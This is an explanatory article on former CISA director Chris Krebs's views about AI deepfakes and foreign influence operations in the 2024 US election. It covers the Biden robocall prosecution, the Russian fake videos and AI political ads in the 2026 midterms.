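# Chris Krebs on AI deepfakes and disinformation in the 2024 US election

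## Who Krebs is and the two kinds of election threat he separates

Christopher Krebs is an American cybersecurity expert and the first director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's civilian cyber defence agency. He led CISA during the November 2020 presidential election. In 2023 and 2024, he commented for CBS News and other outlets on threats to the upcoming presidential election, including the use of artificial intelligence to fake politicians' voices and faces. He expected investigators to catch individual fakes quickly, but worried more about what a steady run of them would do to public trust.

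State and local officials run American elections. CISA cannot give them orders, but it can tell them about threats and help them secure their computers. Krebs described this work to Major Garrett on *Face the Nation* (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2023). He said it began in 2017, a year before President Trump established CISA and put him in charge. He also said that the White House and Congress fully backed the work, and that he briefed the vice president on it several times.

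On November 12, 2020, nine days after election day, a joint statement called the vote the most secure in American history. People often credit the line to Krebs, but when Garrett did so while introducing him, Krebs replied, "this was not my statement. This was not CISA's statement." He said it came from a council of federal, state and local officials who administer elections, together with people from the private companies that support them. Beihl (2025), in *Chilling Trump Order Seeks Retribution Against Former CISA Head*, lists the statement under its formal title, which names the Elections Infrastructure Government Coordinating Council and the Election Infrastructure Sector Coordinating Executive Committees. The correction matters because a bipartisan group of administrators is harder to dismiss than one appointee. Still, CISA published the statement, and Krebs later slipped into saying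 "we" about it. He also acknowledged that it gave the council's view at the time. Checks continued afterwards, and Georgia alone recounted or audited its votes several times.

Trump dismissed him within a week. Zero Day's *Trump Signs Memorandum Revoking Security Clearance of Former CISA Director Chris Krebs* reproduces the tweets, which complained of late voting and of "glitches" in machines that had supposedly moved votes from Trump to Biden, and ended Krebs's job "effective immediately". In *Chris Krebs resigns from SentinelOne following Trump pressure*, the Reuters journalist Raphael Satter writes that Trump fired Krebs for refusing to endorse the president's false claim about the election. Later that month, CBS News' *Ousted Trump cybersecurity director debunks 2020 election rumors* (2020) reported that Krebs had told *60 Minutes* that domestic disinformation about the election was a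 greater risk than foreign disinformation.

### The positions he spoke from

By 2023 Krebs was a paid commentator at CBS News, with the title of cybersecurity expert and analyst. After leaving government, he had also founded a consulting firm, the Krebs Stamos Group, with Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook. According to CRN's *Krebs Leaves SentinelOne Amid Trump Administration Fight* (2025), he had sat on the advisory board of SentinelOne, a California security software company, since June 2021. In November 2023 he became its chief intelligence and public policy officer and president of its advisory arm, PinnacleOne. He was therefore a technology company executive when he made most of his remarks on the 2024 election, even where the on-screen caption named only CBS.

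That company has a stake in how people think about AI. SentinelOne's *An Official Statement in Response to the April 9, 2025 Executive Order* (2025) describes its mission as defending customers and governments with "the most advanced Artificial Intelligence". A seller of such tools gains if buyers believe that attackers are growing more dangerous, and also if they believe that defenders with AI will stay ahead. Krebs expressed the second belief in the spring of 2024, when he told Evan Solomon, the publisher of GZERO Media, a news outlet, that "we" were using AI to far greater effect than "the bad guys". He said attackers could use it for better phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up access) and some research, but he saw no credible reports of AI writing innovative new malware. He also thought the Biden administration's executive order on AI was "hardly" onerous and expected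 Europe's stricter approach to hold Europe back. His employer's customers and investors would have liked to hear these views, which is a reason to give them somewhat less weight.

His remarks about voters deserve less skepticism, because it is hard to see how SentinelOne sells more software when the public distrusts what it reads. And when Solomon asked him for the biggest cyber threat to the elections, Krebs named physical threats to election workers, which no security vendor has a product for, rather than hacking or disinformation. He cited doxing (publishing someone's private details) and swatting (sending armed police to a house with a false emergency call).

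Krebs had a personal stake in one subject, the soundness of the 2020 vote. He had lost his job over it, and by August 2023 the special counsel prosecuting Trump had interviewed him. He told Garrett he would of course testify. Readers can check what he says about 2020 against the recounts and the failed court challenges.

### Interference and influence

Krebs set out the distinction that organises most of his election commentary in an interview with Margaret Brennan, the moderator of *Face the Nation*, on May 19, 2024. Brennan noted that officials were testifying that election infrastructure had never been more secure, while US intelligence agencies reported that China was experimenting with generative AI to sway voters. She asked how people should distinguish that kind of effort from tampering with ballots.

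In CBS News' *Full transcript of "Face the Nation," May 19, 2024* (2024), Krebs agrees with this distinction. Interference is "the technical manipulation of systems", such as breaking into a voter registration database and deleting names, or altering the software that adds up votes. An influence operation is an organised effort, often by a foreign state, to change what voters believe or how they behave without tampering with those systems.

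Krebs thought election systems were "even more safe and secure" than in 2020 because governments had kept investing in them and improving them. But he thought the country faced "a much more precarious threat environment" for influence operations, given their scope and scale and the technology now available to adversaries, including AI and deepfakes.

Auditors can test the first claim, and the evidence for it is better than the evidence for the second. Almost every American vote now leaves a paper record that officials can recount. In the interview with Garrett, Krebs had explained the principle behind this, which engineers call software independence. It means that no single failure of hardware or software should be able to undermine the whole process. He added that the FBI and CISA knew of no adversary able to change or disrupt the casting, counting and certifying of votes, but he complained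 that election offices were too slow to replace old equipment.

Krebs gave examples to show that the influence threat had grown. He said China was active and Russia "very active", and that deepfakes had appeared in Europe and AI content in Moldova, Slovakia and Bangladesh. These examples are evidence of activity, but they don't show whether it changed anyone's vote. Two months earlier, Solomon had asked him whether a Russian group known as Doppelganger had a material impact on election results. Krebs did not really answer. He recalled a former governor telling him in 2019 that all this sounded like opposition research and ordinary campaign hijinks. "That's not totally wrong," Krebs said, except that a foreign security service was now doing it. This is a reason a government might object to such operations, but not evidence of how well they work.

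Krebs gave more detail about Doppelganger's method. Its operators invent personas, or take over accounts that already have some credibility, and join arguments online. They also use "pink slime" sites, which pose as news outlets. Social media users pick up stories from these sites, and the traditional press sometimes picks them up from those users. The operators seldom need to start a new dispute, because they can feed one Americans are already having, which in early 2024 was over the border and immigration. Krebs traced the pattern to Russia's operation in 2016, and said Iran followed in 2020 and China attempted something similar in the 2022 midterms.

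Separating the two threats is also useful in practice because they call for different answers. Technicians can fix a vulnerability in a registration database without infringing anyone's rights. Against an influence operation, American and allied intelligence services can get onto foreign networks, establish that the Russian security services control a particular account, and disrupt it. But their authority ends once an American influencer repeats the story. Krebs told Solomon that it is then "fair game," because the First Amendment protects it as part of the domestic conversation. At the time, the Supreme Court was considering how far officials may go in asking platforms to act on such material. The case, *Murthy v. Missouri*, was brought by states that called the government's contacts with social media companies censorship. Krebs thought the justices sounded dismissive of the states. In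 June 2024 the Court ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing, which left the question open.

A false story about interference is itself a form of influence. The claim that machines had switched votes in 2020 alleged a technical attack, but all of its effects came through what people believed. Better voting machines do not automatically correct such beliefs. Brennan opened the May 2024 interview with a CBS poll from Arizona, in which nearly half of Trump's supporters wanted the state's 2024 result investigated and challenged if Biden won. Krebs blamed incentives, saying that politicians faced few consequences for alleging problems without credible evidence. His two claims are therefore compatible, since elections can become steadily harder to hack while a large part of the public becomes more willing to believe that someone hacked them.

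### Terms, and a list of his statements

Three words recur in this debate, and people often use them as if they meant the same thing.

- **Disinformation** is false or misleading material that someone spreads on purpose. A sham local newspaper that publishes invented crimes by migrants is an example, and a person with a keyboard can produce it without any AI.
- **Synthetic media** is audio, images, video or text that AI has made wholly or in part. A computer-generated portrait on the profile of a person who does not exist is synthetic media. So is a campaign poster that an AI model drew and the campaign labelled as such, which deceives nobody.
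- A **deepfake** is synthetic media that makes a real person appear to say or do something they did not, like the robocall that imitated President Biden's voice before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024.

Krebs used the term "disinformation" loosely. He told Solomon it was the broad name for influence operations, although such operations can also work by amplifying true information.

The table lists his main statements from the two years before the vote. The first does not mention AI. The last, marked with an asterisk, is a recording for which no transcript was found, so its subject is taken from a one-sentence summary in CBS News' *Chris Krebs on TikTok deal*, a page that collects his appearances.

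| Date | Outlet | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 6, 2023 | CBS News, *Face the Nation* | The 2020 statement, security of election systems, threats to election workers |
| Late March 2024 | GZERO Media, interview with Solomon | Foreign influence operations, AI in cybersecurity, regulation of AI |
| May 19, 2024 | CBS News, *Face the Nation* | Interference and influence, deepfakes, the part of technology companies |
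| Before the November 2024 vote* | CBS News, *Face the Nation*, with the election expert David Becker | Misinformation about voting |

### The 2025 investigation and since

Trump returned to office in January 2025, and on April 9 he signed a White House memorandum, *Addressing Risks from Chris Krebs and Government Censorship*, that calls Krebs "a significant bad-faith actor". Its charges cover both kinds of threat Krebs had separated. On influence, it accuses CISA under his leadership of suppressing conservative views under the guise of fighting disinformation, and of coercing social media platforms into helping. On interference, it accuses him of having "falsely and baselessly denied that the 2020 election was rigged and stolen".

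The memorandum stripped Krebs of any security clearance and suspended those of people at organisations associated with him, including SentinelOne. It also directed the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security to review his conduct in government, evaluate everything CISA had done in the previous six years, and send the president a joint report with recommendations. Oddly, the memorandum stated the misconduct as fact without citing evidence, then instructed officials to identify instances of it.

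SentinelOne responded cautiously the same day. Management called the White House "a crucial collaborator", promised to cooperate, and said that fewer than ten employees held clearances. Krebs resigned a week later. "This is my fight, not the company's," he wrote to staff in an email that CRN reviewed. He was blunter in an interview with the *Wall Street Journal*. The Record's *Chris Krebs* quotes him as saying there that the government was "pulling its levers to punish dissent", and Nextgov's *Former cyber official Chris Krebs to leave SentinelOne* (2025) reports his criticism of companies that stayed quiet and hoped the trouble would pass. According to a CBS News summary, the government also revoked his membership of Global Entry, which speeds approved travellers through US border control. The outcome of the review is unclear.

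On June 7, 2026, Krebs appeared on *Face the Nation* as a CBS News cyber contributor to discuss whether the government should regulate AI. His tone on AI and hacking had changed since 2024. In CBS News' *Full transcript of "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan," June 7, 2026* (2026), he speaks of an "avalanche of vulnerabilities" that AI would uncover and says the technology is moving faster than democratic oversight. He no longer worked for a security vendor by then, which might explain some of the shift. The likelier cause, which he gave himself, is Anthropic's announcement that spring of Mythos Preview, an AI model whose hacking ability alarmed banks and cabinet secretaries.

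His quarrel with the administration surfaced again later that month, in a dispute over Anthropic's models. Masnick (2026), in *chris krebs*, quotes an Axios report that Anthropic had enlisted a cybersecurity expert whom the administration viewed as a "radical Democrat", and that Krebs had then celebrated this expert. Masnick thinks the old grudge was the real reason the models went offline. The Axios passage supports only the weaker claim that the optics "added fuel to the fire".

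On July 16, 2026, Trump said in a televised address about the 2020 election that he had declassified documents on interference in it, particularly by China. Three days later, Brennan asked Krebs whether any of this changed his assessment. "Not at all," Krebs replied, according to KYMA's *CBS News contributors on President Trump's primetime address* (2026). He said the released material and six years of court rulings had made him more confident that the 2020 election was secure.

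## Judging how much AI added to the threat

Krebs gave rough estimates of AI's share of the threat several times between mid-2023 and May 2024, but he never gave a number. The estimates concern somewhat different things, so they need to be tested separately.

### What Krebs expected

The earliest comes from a cybersecurity summit covered by The Cipher Brief, a national security news site. The article is undated, but it refers to the upcoming departure of CISA's election lead, Kim Wyman, at the end of July, so it dates from no later than July 2023. Krebs expected a "sporty" election, with more threats than in 2016 or 2020. But he thought disinformation would burn hot and fast, "almost like Ebola", whereas COVID burns longer and spreads more broadly. He expected a false story to burn out before it could jump from one ideologically aligned community to the next.

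In March 2024, Solomon asked Krebs whether advances in AI had made a material difference since the last election. Without mentioning AI, Krebs said the difference was that influence operations now ran alongside technical attacks and had picked up "almost exponentially" since 2016, six years before ChatGPT's release. He discussed AI only when Solomon asked about regulation, and described it as a modest help to attackers.

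Krebs ranked physical threats to election workers above both hacking and disinformation, based on what law enforcement and national security officials told him election offices were asking for. Requests for help are an imperfect measure of danger, though Krebs added that intimidation was already making officials resign. The ranking held up fairly well. In a Brennan Center for Justice survey published that May, 38% of local election officials reported threats, harassment or abuse. On election day, hoax bomb threats, which can be emailed without AI, briefly emptied polling places in Georgia. The FBI said many such threats appeared to come from Russian email domains.

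By May 2024 Krebs was talking about AI more directly. He told Brennan that investigators would catch individual AI fakes quickly, as they had with the New Hampshire robocall, but that he worried more about the "cumulative" effect. He expected "a steady drum beat" rather than a single catastrophic event, and thought it would make voters lose trust in "the overarching information ecosystem". When Brennan said CBS News polls already showed a lack of confidence, Krebs replied that some might call that part of the strategy.

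The Ebola forecast and the drum beat forecast are slightly in tension. If false stories burn out inside like-minded groups, it isn't obvious how they wear down everybody's trust, and Krebs did not explain this. People may hear about fakes much more often than they fall for one, and so become suspicious of real material. In that case, a fake that fools nobody can still do damage, and the number of fakes or views would be a poor measure of that damage.

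### Where AI saves an operation work

In an operation like Russia's Doppelganger, AI changes the cost of some steps much more than others.

The operators begin with personas. AI makes these easy to invent because it can draw the portrait, write the biography and post comments in fluent English. OpenAI reported in May 2024 that people linked to Doppelganger had used its models to write comments in five languages. The operators also take over existing accounts, but AI adds little to that because these accounts are valuable for the followers and history their real owners built up.

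Doppelganger's fake news sites copied real outlets, which gave the operation its name. The 32 web domains that the Justice Department seized from it in September 2024 included imitations of the *Washington Post* and Fox News. Copying a page design was already easy, but filling a site with articles takes labour, and AI can do much of that. The clearest description of this concerns an Iranian group that Microsoft calls Storm-2035, which ran four sites posing as American news outlets. GZERO Media's *How Iran is messing with the US election* reports that the group used AI to write headlines and to reword stolen articles so that they would do better in search engines. Microsoft's *Lead-up to Election Day 2024* (2024) estimates that each site published about eight articles a week, which a couple of human writers could have managed, so AI saved only a modest amount of labour.

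Then a real person with an audience has to repeat the story. The whole operation depends on this step, and it is the one AI helped with least in 2024. Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at Berkeley, explained in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hacking Trump?* (2024) that a deepfake he could only mail to five friends would be very different from one he could spread across Twitter, YouTube and TikTok. More automated accounts do not solve the problem. A Chinese network that Microsoft calls Taizi Flood tagged politicians, celebrities and news outlets in its posts against Senator Marsha Blackburn, and got virtually no response from real users. Darren Linvill, who studies propaganda at Clemson University, explained in NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) that Russian operators have increasingly gotten around the problem by paying influencers.

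### What monitors counted in 2024

The companies and agencies watching foreign operations in 2024 mostly agreed with the view Krebs held in March. OpenAI found in May that operators linked to Russia, China and Iran had used its tools to write articles, invent account biographies and debug code, but had not "meaningfully increased audience engagement or reach". By August, Microsoft had seen nearly all the foreign groups it followed try AI, and many return to older tricks, such as mislabelling a real picture or putting a trusted logo on a false story. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, said in September that AI was speeding up influence operations but had not yet revolutionised them.

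Microsoft's October assessment also gave the reach of particular items, all of them hostile to the politician they depicted.

| False or hostile content | Technique | Reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kamala Harris jokes crudely about attempts on Trump's life | Video with AI-generated audio | Tens of thousands of views on X |
| Harris causes a hit-and-run accident | Staged video | Millions of impressions |
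| A man accuses Tim Walz, Harris's running mate, of sexual assault | Manipulated video, method disputed | Nearly 5 million views on X in under 24 hours |
| Posts against Senator Blackburn | Network of fake accounts | Virtually no authentic engagement |

Microsoft concluded that simple techniques had much more impact and reach than AI content, and it expected AI to remain a "small subset" of the manipulation in the final days. This is probably right, but it rests on few cases, and the Walz video may count against it. Microsoft attributed that video with moderate confidence to Storm-1516, the Russian group behind the hit-and-run video, but noted that researchers were unsure how it had been manipulated. Linvill has since described actors with AI-swapped faces as a hallmark of the group's videos. If the Walz video was made that way, the most-watched item in the table was partly made with AI.

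A better reason to think AI mattered little in 2024 is that Storm-1516 did well with poor fakes. In one of its videos, a man posing as a park ranger accused Harris of killing an endangered rhinoceros in Zambia. Microsoft's analysts found the group's videos clearly scripted and unconvincing. Their strength was the apparent evidence around them. The rhinoceros story had a YouTube channel created for that one upload, a website that repeated it, and a correspondent for the Russian state broadcaster RT who passed it on. More realistic video would not have improved that part of the operation.

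AI's share was small in broader counts too. Meta said after the election that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated during the year's major elections around the world. That figure excludes AI content that the fact-checkers did not rate or did not recognise as AI. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reviewed 78 election deepfakes that *Wired* magazine had collected from around the world. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and judged that someone could have made content similar to the other half without AI at little cost. Their sample includes only known cases, so it can't show how many fakes went unnoticed, but unlike a simple count, their analysis addresses whether the deception needed AI.

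Iran was able to attack the Trump campaign without a deepfake. A unit of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces, took over the email account of a former political adviser and used it to send a senior campaign official a link to a site the unit controlled. In July 2024 an anonymous source began sending internal campaign documents to Politico, including a 271-page dossier on JD Vance, Trump's running mate.

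In an August 12 PBS NewsHour segment by Bennett and Hudgins, Krebs warned that nobody could yet be certain the hack and the leak were connected. In September, US agencies confirmed that Iranian hackers had sent stolen campaign material to news organisations and to people then associated with Biden's campaign, and the Justice Department indicted three members of the Guard Corps. Krebs called the approach the "Russification" of Iranian operations because it repeated Russia's 2016 mix of probing election systems, hacking campaigns and spreading disinformation. AI might have polished the email, but a message from a real colleague's account is convincing anyway. And because the documents were stolen rather than invented, no tool for detecting fakes would have helped the journalists who received them decide whether to publish.

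### The Springfield rumour

The best test of the Ebola forecast is a rumour that Haitian immigrants were eating pets in Springfield, Ohio. It began on Facebook, and Trump repeated it in his debate with Harris on September 10, 2024. The police chief, the mayor and the state's Republican governor all said it was unfounded.

Five days later, Krebs told Brennan that claims like this "tend to be constrained to that platform", but that this time the "firewall" between the extremely online world and the mainstream had broken down. He thought the vast majority of the debate's audience, which he put at 57 million, had never heard the story before. Nielsen, which measures television audiences, counted about 67 million viewers. Krebs also told CBS News that he had watched the rumour circulate for a couple of days and "fully expected it to jump". That seems to conflict with his view in 2023 that such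 stories would stay where they started.

The forecast is more accurate if it is about belief rather than exposure. In a YouGov poll taken shortly after the debate, about half of Trump's supporters said the claim was definitely or probably true, while hardly any of Harris's did. The story reached both sides but persuaded mainly Trump's supporters. It still did harm outside that group. Over the following days, dozens of hoax bomb threats in Springfield closed schools and public buildings.

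AI had almost nothing to do with this. Trump's supporters did share AI pictures of him rescuing cats and ducks, but these were jokes about the rumour and offered no evidence for it. The story spread because a presidential candidate told it to a television audience, and Krebs's epidemic comparison doesn't obviously account for someone like that.

### Whether trust fell

Confidence in the election did not fall in 2024. In October, the Pew Research Center found that 73% of voters expected officials to run the election well. After the election, 88% said they had, compared with 59% after 2020. Nearly all of the improvement since 2020 came from Trump's voters, whose figure rose from 21% to 93%. The obvious explanation is that their candidate won this time. A swing that large would hide a loss of a few points caused by deepfakes.

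Krebs was talking about trust in information generally, so confidence in vote counting is only a rough test of what he said. Trust in the news media is a closer test. Gallup found that 31% of Americans had at least a fair amount of trust in the media in 2024, down one point from 2023. But that measure had been falling since 2018, well before convincing AI fakes were common. There is also no group of Americans who heard nothing about deepfakes in 2024 to compare with the rest.

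Experiments can create such a comparison. In a study published in 2020, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed about 2,000 people in Britain versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. Few were deceived, but the deceptive versions left more people uncertain about what they had seen, and that uncertainty was associated with lower trust in news on social media. Krebs had a similar mechanism in mind.

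The liar's dividend is the related worry that politicians will dismiss real evidence as fake. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested it in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real scandal involving a politician, and some then read a made-up response in which the politician called the story false. The denial won back support when participants had read about the scandal, but mostly failed when they had seen it on video. It did not lower their general trust in the media. The experiments ran between 2020 and 2022, when most people had seen few good fakes, so video may be easier to dismiss now.

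Trump tried something similar in August 2024, when he falsely claimed that Harris had used AI to fabricate the crowd at one of her rallies. A local Fox station had streamed the event live, so the claim was easy to refute. Krebs treated it as an old kind of problem, telling PBS anchor Geoff Bennett that American elections had included "flat-out lies" for decades and that there would be more until voters held people accountable.

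This evidence does not isolate AI's effect on trust in 2024. The surveys cover the right period but cannot separate AI's effect from that of other events, including the election result. The experiments isolate one cause, but they measure the effect of a single exposure within minutes, while Krebs's forecast was about effects that build up over months.

### The 2026 midterms

AI ads came much closer to a steady drum beat in the November 2026 midterms than in 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 ads made or enhanced with AI by May. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports at least 164 by early September, with just under $80 million spent on them. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports 220 ads and $137 million by mid-October. *Political campaigns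 spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives $187 million as the final figure and attributes 90% of the ads to Republican-affiliated groups. For the whole 2024 cycle, the Wesleyan Media Project had identified less than $50,000 in spending on such ads.

The researchers find these ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and watching for AI visuals, so they certainly miss some. They probably missed more in 2024, when fewer people were looking, but that can't explain an increase of more than 3,000-fold. The dollar figures need careful interpretation because they cover any ad made partly with AI, whether it uses a computer-generated background or a deepfake of an opponent.

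Krebs was answering a question about foreign adversaries when he described the drum beat in May 2024, and he expected investigators to catch and prosecute the people behind AI fakes. Most of the money in 2026, however, came from American campaigns and political groups that were advertising openly. Only 30 states required any disclaimer on AI content in political ads, and 27% of the ads Wesleyan found carried one. Isabel Linzer, an analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told PolitiFact that the Trump administration's regular use of AI imagery had helped make the practice normal.

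The AI-generated ads do not seem to have won many races. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won the Senate election in Texas, and Republicans lost heavily elsewhere. Javaid (2026) states her conclusion in her title, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. The claim about voters may be too strong, since Talarico might have won by more without the ads, but there is little evidence that deepfakes decided elections.

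Foreign operators used AI more in 2026 as well. In late October, a month-old account on X posted two videos making a baseless accusation against a Democratic Senate candidate. Researchers attributed the videos to Storm-1516 and thought they had probably been made with the help of AI. Fifteen automated accounts shared the post at once, and about 12 hours later three accounts with large followings shared it too. One video had roughly 857,000 views within a day, before X and the account holders acted. By the following evening, X had suspended the original account and one of the large ones, and the other two had removed their posts, a quick response of the kind Krebs had predicted.

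Other operations used real people's identities. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for* (2026) describes fake celebrities urging people not to vote for Democrats, an effort US intelligence attributed to Russia. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) covers videos that misused private individuals' names and photographs against two Senate candidates. The public learned some of what officials had found from two Democrats in Congress who had read a classified assessment. Officials and others told DiMolfetta (2026) that federal cooperation with states and technology companies had weakened by then (*Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*).

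An Iranian case is the best evidence that AI now helps with the hardest part of an influence operation, getting real people to pass a story on. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write their copy. According to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026), the operatives set out to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world, and Linvill said the copy read well enough for legitimate outlets to publish it. In 2024, Iran's AI-written articles had mostly stayed on its own sham sites.

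It is harder to tell whether all this has reduced trust. The experts in Walker (2026), *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, feared that voters would begin to doubt real material. Krebs had forecast the same thing two years earlier, and it was still a worry about the future. A poll for the political consultants' association found that 95% of likely voters thought it unacceptable for a campaign to fake a video of an opponent saying something they never said. That shows people object to the practice, but not that they have stopped believing genuine videos. A voter who spots a fake and blames the campaign behind it may be judging the evidence well.

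## Answering a particular fake: the Biden robocall and the Georgia video

In May 2024, Krebs told Brennan that AI-enabled fakes would be "immediately detected", investigated quickly and prosecuted, basing this on the New Hampshire robocall. "And that's what's happening right now," he added, according to the CBS News transcript. He was right about the detection and investigation, but no one had announced criminal charges when he spoke, and a jury later acquitted the man who ordered the call. Five days before the November election, Russian operators released a fake video about illegal voting in Georgia. That video is a harder test of Krebs's prediction because its makers were out of reach of American police.

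### The robocall

The fullest account of the robocall is the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks. FCC investigators obtained the emails and texts of Steve Kramer, a political consultant from New Orleans. Kramer had worked for Dean Phillips, the congressman challenging Biden for the Democratic nomination, though Phillips's campaign denied any part in the scheme.

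On Friday, January 19, 2024, four days before the primary, Kramer asked the company Voice Broadcasting to make about 25,000 calls on Sunday night. At 8:57 the next morning he emailed a script to Paul Carpenter, a street magician who knew how to use AI tools. Carpenter sent back two versions of the recording at 10:13. He made them with ElevenLabs' voice generator. He estimated that this took about 20 minutes, according to Engadget's *FCC fines political consultant $6 million for deepfake robocalls*. Kramer's father paid Carpenter $150.

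The cloned voice used one of Biden's favourite words, "malarkey", and told Democrats to save their vote for the general election. "Your vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday," it said. This was misleading, since voting in a primary does not stop anyone from voting in November. Kramer had the calls display the phone number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party, and the recording told people to ring it if they wanted no more calls. Sullivan was the treasurer of a group asking voters to write in Biden's name, which was not on the ballot because of a dispute over the primary's date.

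Voice Broadcasting placed 9,581 calls on Sunday evening, the last at 7:12. The first confused recipient reached Sullivan at about 6:17, but she thought little of it. By eight o'clock she had received ten more calls from unfamiliar numbers. She returned one, and a woman told her that President Biden had called. Sullivan left her dinner to deal with the problem.

People detected the fake within hours, but only after the last call had gone out. Recipients complained to the number on their screens, which belonged to Sullivan. She knew the message was false, so no one had to analyse the audio. Kramer later told investigators he had picked her because he knew she would "blow it up", and Newsday's *Consultant on trial for AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden* reports that he told her the same thing in a phone call months later. He said he had wanted to warn the country about AI, but Sullivan testified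 that she did not believe him.

His behaviour at the time gives some reason to doubt him. He told Carpenter that nobody could trace a spoofed call (one that shows a false number), asked him to delete their emails, and on Monday morning texted him a news story about the robocall with the message "shhhhhhh". He may have wanted people to discover the call but not the caller. If he did choose Sullivan for her contacts, the speed of detection is weaker evidence about the country's defences than Krebs assumed, because someone who only wanted to keep Democrats at home could have shown a number that nobody answered.

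Sullivan reported the calls to the state attorney general on Monday morning. The attorney general's office issued a public warning that day, before the polls opened. The warning, the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Voter Suppression Robocall Complaint to Election Law Unit* (2024), said the voice appeared to be artificial, told voters to disregard the message, and explained that they could vote in both elections. The White House also confirmed that Biden had not recorded the message.

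Investigators were quick too, because telephone companies have a system for tracing illegal calls. An industry consortium follows a call back from carrier to carrier until it finds the customer who placed it. By February 6, sixteen days after the robocalls, this tracing had led investigators to Lingo Telecom, the carrier where many of the calls originated, and to Life Corporation, the Texas company whose equipment had sent them. The attorney general named both companies, but not Kramer, in the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024).

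The public learned Kramer's name on February 23, when Carpenter told his story to NBC News. Kramer admitted responsibility three days later. Investigators probably knew already, because the FCC identifies him as the client by citing Life Corporation's answer to a subpoena, dated February 7.

### Charges, fines and a verdict

The state announced its charges on May 23, four days after Krebs said that prosecution was happening. The New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024) lists 13 felony counts of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate, one of each per named recipient. Connecticut Public (2024) reported that grand juries had returned the indictments earlier that month, so some may already have existed when Krebs spoke. He may have heard that charges were coming, or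 he may have been referring loosely to the investigation. The League of Women Voters, a civic group, had sued Kramer in March, but that was a private lawsuit.

The robocall led to four main legal proceedings.

| Proceeding | Main issue | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FCC against Lingo Telecom | Failure to authenticate caller ID properly | $1 million settlement, August 2024 |
| FCC against Kramer | False caller ID | $6 million fine, September 2024 |
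| New Hampshire against Kramer | Voter suppression, impersonating a candidate | Acquittal on all 22 remaining counts, June 2025 |
| League of Women Voters and three voters against Kramer | Voter intimidation, illegal robocalls | $22,500 default judgment, November 2025 |

The FCC fined Kramer for the false phone number. Federal law forbids showing misleading caller ID with intent to defraud or cause harm, regardless of the call's content. The commission checked 3,000 of the calls, set a base fine of $1,000 for each, and doubled the amount because the conduct was deliberate, egregious and harmful. It also cited the misuse of AI as a reason for a heavy penalty. But the same law would have applied to a human impressionist using Sullivan's number, and it would not have covered posting the cloned voice on social media.

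At the criminal trial, Kramer did not dispute that he had arranged the calls. *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025) reports that he argued the suppression law did not apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll, unsanctioned by the national Democratic Party. His lawyers added that the recording never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary. Jurors did not have to explain their verdict, but these arguments depended heavily on the odd status of that year's primary, so a similar call before an ordinary election might well end in a conviction.

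Kramer lost the civil case, partly because he never answered it. A defendant who defaults concedes the facts alleged against him, and the plaintiffs had a lower standard of proof to meet than the prosecutors did. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) proposed $2,500 for each of the three voters, tripled because Kramer had acted knowingly, and an order barring him from repeating the conduct. The district judge approved the report on November 21. Life Corporation and Voice Broadcasting had already accepted a consent judgment in May, according to the League of Women Voters' *Federal Court Approves a Consent Agreement To Protect Citizens* (2025).

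Kramer told reporters that he would pay neither the judgment nor the fine (Insurance Journal, 2025). He was still refusing to pay the fine, according to a February 2026 update to *Individual Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (Werner, 2024).

Krebs's word "prosecuted" proved literally correct, but it suggested that the law would punish people who did this and so deter others. The attorney general had hoped for the same thing when he announced the charges. The case showed other consultants that investigators will probably find them and that a phone company may pay a large settlement, but not that they would go to prison.

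No one seems to have published a measurement of the call's effect on turnout. The three voters who sued all recognised the fake and voted anyway, but people who join a lawsuit about voting are not typical voters. A researcher with Kramer's list could check it against the state's record of who voted, but a fair comparison would be hard to find because Kramer chose people who were already likely to vote in the Democratic primary. The call did not change the winner, since Biden beat Phillips by more than 50,000 write-in votes, several times the number of calls.

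### The Georgia video

On October 31, 2024, a video spread on X in which a man said he had come from Haiti six months earlier and was already a US citizen. He claimed to have several Georgia identity cards and to be voting for Harris in more than one county. The story was implausible because immigrants normally need years of permanent residence before they can become citizens. Defense One's *Russia produced fake video of immigrant election fraud in Georgia, officials say* reports that some well-known Republicans shared the video anyway. CNN later reported that an American influencer said a pro-Kremlin propagandist had paid him $100 to post it.

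Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, called the video false the same day and asked X to take it down. On November 1, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the FBI and CISA jointly attributed it to "Russian influence actors" (ODNI, 2024).

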